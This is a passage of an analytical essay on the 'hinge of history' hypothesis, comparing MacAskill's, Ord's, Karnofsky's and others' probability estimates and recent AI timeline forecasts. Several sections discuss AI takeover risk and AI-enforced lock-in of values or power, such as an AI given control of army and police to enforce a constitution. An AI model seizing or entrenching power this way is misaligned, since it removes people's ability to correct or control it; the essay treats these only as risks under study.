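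The book and the chapter are compatible. In the book, MacAskill said only that lock-in might come soon, while in the chapter he asked whether we are among the million most influential people out of an astronomical number. But his estimates of the risks had already begun to rise. In an endnote to the book, he put the chance of an AI takeover this century at about 3 per cent, three times the figure he had given in January 2020 for existential risk from all causes.

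### Why he changed his mind

In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he took "really quite seriously" the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. He had also come to take much more seriously the idea that an intelligence explosion could soon follow. By then he was working on AI at Forethought, a research organisation. When the interviewer, Wiblin, asked about his old scepticism, MacAskill gave three reasons for revising it.

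The first was that people who took the inside view had made better predictions. In January and February 2020, people who took the exponential growth in coronavirus cases seriously could see that the virus would transform the world, while those relying on broad trends would have expected life to go on much as usual. MacAskill thought that people he knew of who took the inside view had also been right about when a vaccine would arrive, solar power and the effects of making AI systems larger. Some had bet their own money and earned far more than the market return.

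In 2019, William MacAskill compared seeming to live at the hinge of history to being dealt a perfectly ordered pack of cards, and suspected that the explanation was bad reasoning. Bad reasoning is a less likely explanation if the people who reach this conclusion have been right about other surprising things, so their track record would partly answer his objection.

But it does little to offset the low prior. Suppose that people who reason well get such questions right four times in five, and people who reason badly get them right half the time. Good reasoners are then (0.8/0.5)^4, or about 6.6, times as likely as bad ones to get four out of four right. If the evidence for the hinge becomes stronger by this full factor, the Bayes factor in MacAskill's 2019 example rises from 100 to 660, which turns a prior of 1 in 100,000 into a posterior of about 0.7 per cent. That is still within his original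 range.

Even this gives the comparison too much credit. MacAskill said he had made it informally and wished he had done it more formally. He seems to have chosen the cases afterwards, and he didn't mention any failures. The predictions also came true or false within a few years, so they are very different from claims about the next million years. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his new views.

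His second reason was that the evidence about AI had become far better. When he first wrote about the hinge, most arguments about superintelligence concerned hypothetical systems. By 2025 there were models that did fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and well-documented trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. This evidence is directly relevant to predicting when AI will automate research, but is of little use for predicting how long the effects will last.

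The third reason was that AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress towards human-level AI in the next five to ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that this period could be brief. The computing power used for the largest training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and they think it can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits constrain it. At the recent rate, that would take about six years.

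This is the only one of the three reasons that helps explain why the hinge should be now. In his chapter, MacAskill had objected that fast economic growth doesn't single out this century, because it could continue for up to 10,000 years. A rapid rise in AI's share of the economy must end much sooner. But this is only a reason to expect human-level AI at a particular time, and doesn't show that its arrival would decide the distant future.

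According to *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, the published summary of the interview, MacAskill believes we are entering "one of the most critical periods for humanity ever". This is a weaker claim than the hinge of history hypothesis, since a period can be one of the most critical without being the most influential.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with the first atomic bomb falling on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins and the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. People and institutions would not speed up to match, so it would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

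Their argument depends on how quickly research effort grows. The number of human researchers, adjusted for quality, grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so each year developers could run about 25 times as many equally able AI researchers. This adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the work, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, its growth largely determines how fast the total grows.

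More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard kind of economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes research only about 30 times faster. The exponent of −2.4 means that each advance makes the next one harder to find. For a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort has to double roughly every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

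They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the ten years after it matches human effort:

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | no growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

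Even the conservative case gives more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, so they raise the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. (When they draw their conclusion, they give the conservative growth as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own scenario, but ten million is still a thousand times more than they need.)

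This margin depends heavily on the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different one, crediting Philip Trammell with the point, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. This is because more and more of the remaining work is waiting for experiments that have to happen one after another. Multiplying effort by 10 million then raises technological growth to 19.6 per cent a year, not far above the 15 per cent that would count as a tenfold acceleration. The calculation also leaves out ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions.

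They call a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "more likely than not". That decade would start soon after AI matches human research effort, not in 2025. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades. Both claims assume that developers keep making AI systems larger and that countries don't agree to slow AI development.

The argument doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves ever faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give only a roughly even chance that progress in AI software would accelerate once AI did the research. This requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the software's performance. Otherwise, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Commenting online as wdmacaskill, MacAskill later said his best guess was that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years' worth of AI progress in one year. He gave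 much larger software explosions a probability of 10 to 20 per cent.

He told 80,000 Hours that the best reason to expect a slower transition was that people might not want a fast one. Scientists could probably have cloned humans some time ago but have chosen not to, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. Many small restrictions could slow AI in the same way without a formal treaty. But he expected the pressure to build up as the technology became cheaper and more countries gained access.

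### From fast change to lasting change

In 2020, MacAskill argued that fast change makes the distant future harder to influence because it upsets long-term plans. If AI compressed a century of change into a decade, it might upset them ten times as fast. He responds to this worry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He argues that a civilisation that had invented almost everything that can be invented would no longer face disruption from new technology, and that an intelligence explosion could bring it close to that point within years or decades.

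AI could also remove other causes of change, such as rulers dying, their successors having different values, and later officials reinterpreting their laws. MacAskill imagines a dominant government that trains an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it control of the army and police, and stores copies of it in several places. If later versions interpreted the constitution differently, the government could reload the original and ask it what the constitution meant, which MacAskill compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

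He takes this argument from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, who argue that AI could preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and that institutions built on it could pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. This also fills a gap in Shulman's earlier case against the uniform prior. He had proposed spreading the chance of lock-in over levels of technology instead of over calendar years, which requires some idea of which technologies would make it possible. Finnveden and colleagues argue that general AI is one of them. It also supports Karnofsky's third step, that whatever replaces humans could create a stable civilisation, which he had called one of the less developed parts of his series.

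Lock-in can begin with a temporary arrangement. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He thinks it may already be possible to start such a process, given how soon human-level AI could arrive.

The same reasoning could imply that an earlier period was the most influential. MacAskill thinks the United States might win the race to superintelligence and AI might then enforce institutions based on the ideals of the country's founders. If so, that small group in the eighteenth century had an enormous influence on the distant future. The founders couldn't have known this, which matters for his measure of influentialness, but people today may also be unable to foresee which of their decisions will last.

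He has also changed his mind about how soon people might settle space. In his chapter, he thought they might stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, which weakened the single-planet argument for this century. In 2025 he thought widespread space settlement might become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If star systems are also easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. The single-planet argument then favours this century much more strongly than it did in the chapter.

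By contrast, he now gives extinction less weight in the argument. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75 per cent less than it seems. This weakens the time-of-perils case for the hinge of history hypothesis, but not the lock-in case.

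### The nearest thing to a new figure

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall "by about a third this century", mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects this century to settle, on average, about a third of today's uncertainty about how good the future will be. If that uncertainty were divided evenly among the million centuries of his 2019 example, each would settle only a millionth of it.

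This doesn't tell us how likely he thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is. If there is a one in three chance that lock-in this century settles everything, and otherwise nothing is settled until later, the expected fall in variance is a third and this century has a one in three chance of being decisive. But the expected fall is also a third if this century is certain to settle a third of the variance and a single later century settles the rest, in which case the later century is more decisive. The fall in variance also doesn't measure what people can do, so in MacAskill's terms it shows how pivotal this century is but not how influential.

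His other figures have also risen:

| Question | 2019 to 2020 | 2022 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformation of growth or AI progress | about 10 per cent within a century | no figure | over 1 in 3 for an intelligence explosion starting within ten years |
| Existential risk | about 1 per cent this century, from all causes | about 3 per cent this century, from AI takeover | 1 to 10 per cent, from AI |
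| Hinge of history hypothesis | 0.1 to 1 per cent | "quite unlikely" | no figure |

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the longer essay, gives the figure for an intelligence explosion. He repeated the range for AI risk in his comments as wdmacaskill, where he also put total existential risk a little below 20 per cent. That is close to the figure he had abandoned by 2020 because it was really Ord's, although the newer figure includes futures of almost no value as well as extinction.

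His earlier figures implied that, if a growth revolution happened, there was at most a one in ten chance that it would make the hinge of history hypothesis true. Applying the same ratio to his new figure of one in three gives about 3 per cent. His estimate of the variance suggests that he would now choose a higher ratio, because he would be unlikely to expect this century to settle so much if he still thought an intelligence explosion would rarely have lasting effects.

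He thinks that an earlier arrival of AI would probably give some people more influence and others less. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, he and a co-author compare what altruists could achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. An early date leaves fewer people working on the risks, so each can do more, but leaves less time to gain money, staff and understanding. They estimate that the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable with the 2035 date than the 2027 one, assuming AI does not take over. They think people who can work on preventing a takeover now probably have the most influence if AI comes early, while donors may have more if it comes somewhat later. People trying to improve the future in other ways probably have the most if it takes more than ten years.

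In 2022 MacAskill argued for patience because he thought people in later centuries would know more and have better opportunities. That argument still applies, but only to a wait of a decade or two, because he now expects the opportunity to pass.

He also thinks, according to Wiblin's summary of a February 2026 interview, that a handful of people inside AI companies decide how AI systems behave, and that these choices may affect the character of superintelligence. Someone could accept this and still doubt that an ordinary donor today is among the most influential people in history.

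### Ord's broad timelines

Ord's starting probability for a decisive event this century was 2.5 or 5 per cent. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent confidence interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred. The median puts at least half of the probability well within this century, though these figures are for AI rather than the hinge of history hypothesis.

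In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he explained why the interval is so wide. Well-informed people disagree about when such AI will arrive, so anyone who gives a narrow range of dates has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. In the interview he added that trends in test scores can't show how many further abilities AI will need. Training also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, whereas an AI system learning to run a profitable café by the same method might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

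Ord disagrees with MacAskill mainly about what happens next. He thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely, because progress may level off as the problems become harder, even if AI can do everything human researchers do. A slower transition would give people more time to stop and more warning, since weaker systems would cause smaller disasters first. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one. He points out that most researchers who could clone humans don't want to, and that this restraint has held without inspectors in every laboratory.

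A moratorium on superintelligence would complicate any estimate for this century. If it lasted 200 years, later generations would make the decisive choice, but the people who established the moratorium would have given them that choice.

### Reasons to keep the estimate low

In 2021 Vinding argued against a growth explosion, which is one of the main reasons for a high estimate. His argument about the falling growth rate doesn't apply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they rely on trends in AI rather than a pattern in past economic growth. His point about physical limits is harder to answer, since an electric motor that is already 90 per cent efficient can't become much more efficient, no matter how many AI researchers work on it.

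MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the speed of progress is an average over all fields, so a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even with none in medicine or particle physics. Rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology might be enough. Averaging makes their forecast more plausible but weakens its connection to the hinge of history hypothesis. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how much knowing all of mathematics would change the world, and that it might matter less than the atomic bomb. Lock-in would require fast progress in the technologies that give people lasting control, and fast average progress doesn't guarantee that.

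The philosopher David Thorstad challenges both the time of perils and the intelligence explosion. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make it especially valuable to reduce that risk. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r

Removing all of this century's risk raises the expected value of the future to v/r. The gain is exactly v, one century's worth of value, whether r is large or small. With Ord's risk of one in six, for example, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries, and making this one safe raises that to six. If the risk instead vanished after this century and a million safe centuries followed, removing a one in six risk now would add about 167,000 centuries to the expected future. The case for the time of perils therefore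 depends almost entirely on the later fall in risk, and Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting one, such as growing wisdom or settling other planets.

Superintelligence might also bring lasting safety, but Thorstad doubts the kind of AI self-improvement that this idea usually assumes. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that claims of such self-improvement are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. His reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing power may bring much smaller increases in intelligence.

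These are good objections to an explosion that relies on software improving itself, to which MacAskill gives no more than a 50% chance. They are weaker against a century of progress in a decade, because large numbers of AI systems doing research could achieve that without ever becoming more intelligent than people. The point about slow steps applies to both, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion becomes unclear there. Thorstad has been developing these criticisms into a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which argues for giving more attention to the short and medium term.

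The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI's future behind the high estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each takes time, and the last can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They don't think intelligence alone makes a system powerful, since people decide what it may do and what it can control.

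On this view, AI could be as important as the industrial revolution without any short period in which a few people decide the distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MacAskill that institutions change slowly, but they expect this to slow the effects of AI, while he expects AI to change the world before institutions can respond. He concedes part of their point, and told 80,000 Hours that new ideas might spread so slowly that their effect is much smaller. But slow adoption by most organisations would not protect them if one government or company adopted AI quickly and used it to gain control. One such case would be enough for MacAskill's argument, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if the obstacles slow every actor that could become powerful enough to dominate the rest.

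## Whether the published figures answer the same question

The highest estimate, Karnofsky's 30 per cent, is 300 times the lowest, the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range. A person could accept both without contradiction, because they are probabilities of different things. Karnofsky's figure is the chance both that humans stop being the main force in world events and that people this century have the best opportunity humans will ever get to shape what follows. MacAskill's is the chance that a unit of resources can do more good this century than in any other.

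The table lists each published estimate with the claim it applies to. Several come from comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Some are stated in words rather than numbers, or are one author's guess about what other people think.

| Author and date | Claim | Unit | Conditions | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2019 | This is the most influential century ever | Century | A vast future lies ahead (added in 2020) | 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 per cent |
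| Longtermists MacAskill knew, 2019 | This is the most influential century ever | Century | None stated | None | Over 30 per cent (his impression) |
| A commenter, 2019 | This is the most influential time ever | Not stated | None stated | None | Over 1 per cent |
| Wiblin, 2020 | This is the most influential century ever | Century | None stated | None | About 10 per cent (where he expected the debate to settle) |
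| Ord, 2019 | Extinction or permanent lock-in happens this century | Century, measured in lives | Neither has happened yet | 2.5 or 5 per cent | Could "easily" pass 10 per cent |
| Kiely, 2019 | This century is more influential than any later one | Century | Fixed extinction risks, at most 1,000 centuries | 4.65 or 10.09 per cent | None |
| A second commenter, 2019 | The most influential moment comes in the next ten centuries | Ten centuries | A large future | About 2 per cent | None |
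| A third commenter, 2019 | Influence is falling, so the present outranks all later times | Not stated | No further evidence | Arguably over 5 per cent | None |
| MacAskill, 2020 and 2022 | We are among the million most influential people ever | Person | 100 trillion to a trillion trillion future people | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million trillion | Words only: "quite unlikely" |
| Parfit, as MacAskill reads him | We are among the very most influential people ever | Person | None | None | Over 10 per cent (MacAskill's guess) |
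| MacAskill, 2022 | We are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years | Person | Billions to hundreds of billions of people | Words only: unlikely | None |
| *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* | We live in the period when altruists should spend, not save | 20 years out of 1,000 | There is one such period | 1 in 50 | None |
| Mogensen, 2022 | We are among the million most influential people alive now or later | Person | A 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 | None |
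| Karnofsky, 2021 | People launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation this century | Century | They do so within 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | This is the most important century for humanity | Century | None | None | 30 per cent |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | This is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy | Century | None | None | 15 per cent |
| MacAskill, 2025 | This is "one of the most critical periods" ever | Period | None | None | Words only |

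Nearly all the tiny figures are priors and nearly all the large ones are posteriors, so comparing them directly makes the authors seem to disagree more than they do.

### Importance and influence

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman pointed out that MacAskill's measure differs from an era's total influence, which he preferred to call "importance". What people do in a certain century may matter a great deal even if one more person or dollar makes little difference.

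The reason is diminishing returns. In one example, Shulman makes the simple assumption that the benefit of spending grows with its logarithm, so every doubling of the total adds the same amount. The benefit of one more dollar is then proportional to the stakes divided by the total spending. An extra dollar therefore does no more good in a century with ten times the stakes and ten times the spending than in an ordinary century. Shulman also cites the eradication of smallpox, which did far more good for its cost than the programmes open to donors in today's more crowded field of global health. He expected that the growth of longtermism would similarly reduce how much each longtermist can do.

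Another commenter pointed out that, by MacAskill's definition, a century could settle the fate of civilisation and still have little influence. This would happen if people in the next century built a single world authority that permanently fixed good values and prevented almost all existential risk, and if concern for the distant future was by then so common that every reasonably useful project already had funding.

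A quiet period can also be very influential. MacAskill suggested that in 150 years hardly anyone may care about the distant future. If so, the few people who had inherited money to help future generations could achieve an unusual amount. A commenter imagined that asteroids and supervolcanoes were the main threats to humanity. The danger would be no greater this century than before, but people in earlier centuries could do nothing about it, and people in later centuries would not need to because they would be spread over several planets.

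Very small populations are a harder case. Max Daniel wondered in the comments whether the most influential people lived when humanity was close to dying out, or when a group of perhaps 70 people settled North America. Any one of the 70 might have determined whether the group survived. But he noted that an altruist among them would have helped hunt bison, as everyone else did. These people therefore had almost no influence if influence means how much altruistic aims change what a person does.

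The answer also depends on whose values count, as it did for MacAskill's Victorian donor. One commenter assumed, as an example, a 20 per cent chance that people should promote the values they have now, and concluded that the chance of living in a hinge period should then be nearly 20 per cent. That figure is not based on AI, extinction or the length of the future.

### Rank and size

Calling a century the most influential ranks it but doesn't show how large its lead is. Some century must rank highest even if influence hardly varies. One commenter thought the real issue was whether the differences in influence are large or only a factor of about 1.5.

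An example in MacAskill's chapter shows why this matters to a donor. The donor's best option today is worth 1. A successor has a 50 per cent chance of finding an option worth 2, and will otherwise have one worth 0.5. The successor's expected value is 1.25, so the donor should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.65 and the donor should spend now. At 40 per cent, the expected value is 1.1, so the donor should still pass the money on, even though the present is more likely than not to be the better time to spend.

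A small probability can also give a donor a strong reason to spend now. Suppose a donor sees a 1 per cent chance that this century is 1,000 times as influential as the next, and otherwise thinks the two are equal. In expectation, this century is then about 11 times as influential as the next, although the probability is no higher than the top of MacAskill's range.

Kiely's priors have a related weakness. A commenter objected that if humanity is about to die out and nobody can do much about it, this century ranks above all later ones, but donors can achieve very little. Such cases raise the probability without raising the value of spending.

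### What early AI does to each claim

In the comments on the 2019 post, MacAskill listed factors that affect how influential people at a given time are. They have more influence if there are pivotal events they can affect and if they understand how to affect them. They have less if the population is large, if others are already spending heavily on the long run, or if an earlier event has already fixed the outcome.

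Powerful AI within a few years would change several of these at once. It would make the period more pivotal if a takeover or a lock-in is at stake. It would also attract other people's money and attention, and leave less time to find out what helps. Suppose the stakes of the coming decade and total spending on the problem both rise tenfold, and having less time cuts the chance that a donor picks the right project from 60 to 30 per cent. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do half as much expected good as before, despite the higher stakes. If spending only doubled, the extra dollar would do two and a half times as much good as before.

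A short deadline also affects researchers and donors differently, as MacAskill and his co-author argued in 2026. A single figure for "this century" does not show that difference.

Early AI can reduce what people today can do and still raise their influence relative to people at other times. If AI locks in one set of values in the 2030s, nobody in the 2100s will be able to change them, so even a crowded and badly informed decade before the lock-in outranks every later one. That decade may still rank below some earlier ones. Shulman thought an extra altruist might have achieved more in 1960, and a reader of Karnofsky's series suggested that the best opportunities to influence AI may have come during the world wars or the cold war, or when the West became dominant. The prospect of early AI therefore supports the claim that no later century will be as influential as this one much more strongly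 than the claim that no earlier century was.

### The next thousand years

A donor choosing between spending now and saving needs to compare the present with only some later times, and not with the past. Greg Lewis made this point in the comments, which led MacAskill to consider the narrower claim that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years.

The comparison leaves out people in the past because nobody can send them money. MacAskill notes a possible exception for anyone who accepts a non-causal decision theory, in which a choice can be relevant to events it does not cause. The past is still useful as evidence. If the period when the world religions were founded was especially influential, a period when new ideologies are founded may be too.

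People in the very distant future are left out because savings are unlikely to reach them. MacAskill thought the risk of losing a small fund was below 2 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent, the chance that the fund lasts is about 13 per cent over a century and 1 in 600 million over a thousand years. He warns against treating longer periods as impossible, since a surviving fund might own a large share of the world's wealth, and even a tiny chance of that could have great expected value. One commenter on the 2019 post doubted that such cases should count for much, because there is a limit to how good the future can be, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of all wealth would add little, and because a foundation that owned half the world would probably face new taxes.

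The prior for the restricted claim depends heavily on the unit:

- For one century out of ten, it is 1 in 10, and the evidence needs a Bayes factor of 9 to reach even odds.
- For the 20-year period in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, it is 1 in 50, and the factor is 49.
- For a million people out of 100 billion, it is 1 in 100,000, and the factor is about 100,000.

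MacAskill counts people because those alive at the same time have such different opportunities. That is a fair reason, but neither the donor nor the people who might inherit the money are random members of the next 100 billion people. If a fund passes to one trusted successor every 30 years, the donor has about 33 successors over the millennium, which gives a prior of about 1 in 34. This is close to the commentary's 1 in 50, which its author thought was probably enough by itself to justify spending at least something now.

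So the prior is no longer astronomically low once the claim is one a donor can act on. MacAskill's objection still applies. He argues that living on a single planet and growing fast favour each of the next few centuries about equally. Evidence about AI is more useful, because it can favour the next few decades over the rest of the millennium.

### "Most important" or extremely important

A commenter on Karnofsky's post about the burden of proof raised a different comparison, between an AI revolution and later ones. They supposed that AI would bring a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, and asked how many more of that size would follow before a stable galactic civilisation. The commenter thought the answer could change the probability of Karnofsky's claim, that this is the most important century, by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred, but would have little effect on what people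 should do now. They suggested that Karnofsky would do better to argue only that AI will be extremely important.

Another reader replied that the most important century need not contain the most important revolution, because a period's importance depends on how much of all the remaining growth and technological change falls within it. By this measure, the thousand years after the industrial revolution will probably be the most important millennium, even if farming or AI matters more than the industrial revolution itself. The reader thought there would probably be later revolutions as important as AI, but saw a good chance that AI would speed up progress enough to bring many of them into this century. The reader could not see how to argue that this chance was as low as 10 per cent.

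Suppose ten revolutions remain, including AI, and each is equally likely to be the most important. If they come in ten different centuries, including this one, this century has a 1 in 10 chance of containing the most important one. If AI brings others forward so that seven of the ten come this century, the chance is 7 in 10.

This is a good answer about importance but a weaker one about influence, because people alive now might be able to affect only the first of those seven revolutions. AI systems or digital people might carry out most of the seven, much faster than humans could follow. Karnofsky writes that if change keeps accelerating, a digital person in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade, more advanced ones might later claim the most important day, and all of them could be right. By MacAskill's measure, an altruist today would then want to get resources to that decade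 or that day.

Karnofsky agreed that he was making two different claims. He thought this century was substantially less likely to be literally the "most important" than to bring transformative AI, though he still gave the first claim a decent chance. He kept the phrase "most important century" because "extraordinarily important century" did not convey how high he thought the stakes were. He would still consider the series mostly right if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. The reader who had raised the question remained less convinced that lock-in would happen this century, and could imagine humans being replaced by successors who still had much technology left to invent.

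MacAskill would say that the difference between "most" and "extremely" matters for what to do. If a later time will be more influential, he argues, the obvious strategy is to send resources to it. Whether he is right depends on whether the resources would last until then. After an AI takeover, or a lock-in by a hostile government, the savings of today's altruists might be worthless, even if a bigger revolution lay ahead. If AI leaves property and institutions intact, as the industrial revolution largely did, MacAskill is right that a bigger revolution later is a reason to save.

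### Which figures can be compared

Wiblin's 10 per cent and MacAskill's 0.1 to 1 per cent are both estimates of the probability of the same claim after considering the evidence. They differ by at least a factor of ten, and no difference in definitions explains the gap.

Ord's 5 per cent and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 conflict much less than they seem to because, as MacAskill told Ord, they are "priors over different propositions". Someone could give a decisive event this century a 5 per cent chance and think that, if it happened, there was a one in five chance that people now could do more about it than people at any other time could do about anything. That person would give MacAskill's claim a 1 per cent chance. Kiely's 4.65 per cent is close to Ord's figure only by coincidence, since it comes from an assumed extinction risk and a comparison with later centuries.

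Ord's prior of 5 per cent is easier to compare with Karnofsky's 15 per cent, because both mainly concern whether something permanent happens this century, although Ord's also covers extinction. Moving from 5 to 15 per cent requires a Bayes factor of about 3.4, roughly the strength of evidence MacAskill attributes to one good trial.

Figures for people and figures for centuries can't be compared directly. About 8 billion people are alive today. Even if the million most influential people ever were certain to be among them, a person picked at random would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of that million. If the probability is instead Karnofsky's 15 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 53,000. MacAskill can therefore call the hypothesis in his chapter quite unlikely without disagreeing with Karnofsky.

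MacAskill did not always separate the claim about a century from the claim about a person. When Lewis asked him on the EA Forum whether the paper implied a central estimate of 0.1 per cent or 1 in a million, he chose 0.1 per cent and quoted his 2019 range, which was for a century. Even if this century were certain to be the most influential, the probability for a random living person would be at most an eighth of that. He may have meant that well-off altruists have far better opportunities than a random person, but that would be a separate argument.

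That leaves Karnofsky's 15 per cent and MacAskill's 0.1 to 1 per cent for this century. For MacAskill's claim to follow from Karnofsky's three steps, humanity's successors must also lock in their values this century, and people now must be able to affect which ones. If each of these has a one in four chance, Karnofsky's 1 in 6 becomes about 1 per cent, the top of MacAskill's range. If each has an even chance, it becomes about 4 per cent. Beyond these two conditions, differences in definition account for little of the gap, because no later century can be more influential once values are locked in, and MacAskill already believes that earlier ones were less so. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about the facts, mainly how likely a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution is this century.

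## How far earlier and faster AI can raise the probability

Since MacAskill and Karnofsky made their estimates, forecasters have moved their dates for a transformation by AI decades earlier, and many of them now expect it to go quickly once it starts. This makes the hinge of history hypothesis more probable, but how much more depends on the period considered. Earlier dates for AI can multiply the probability that the decisive events begin within ten years, but they raise the probability for the whole century much less, because Karnofsky already thought in 2021 that transformative AI would probably arrive by 2100.

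### From 2060 to the 2030s

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 saw an even chance of human-level AI by about 2060, and in 2021 Karnofsky chose the same year for transformative AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a later survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. AI could also complete three-hour coding tasks 80 per cent of the time by April 2026, although most forecasters on LEAP, a newer panel that includes experts and superforecasters, had expected this to take until the end of the year.

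Individual forecasters now give much earlier dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. One of its milestones is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. A new model had also impressed him so much that he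 cut the task length he thought necessary for the milestone from three years of human work to one. With a doubling every 4 months, this change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group's dates changed little over the summer. The dates then moved sharply in November. Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, would arrive before 2029. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the group's forecasters expect it in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development.

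In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a later median date for full automation, 2040.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Surveyed AI researchers | Human-level AI | 2060 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 2060 |
| 2026, before November | Alexander | AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
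| July 2026 | Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Part of the spread between 2027 and 2040 comes from differences in the milestones being forecast rather than disagreement about timing. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before AI automated the rest of the economy.

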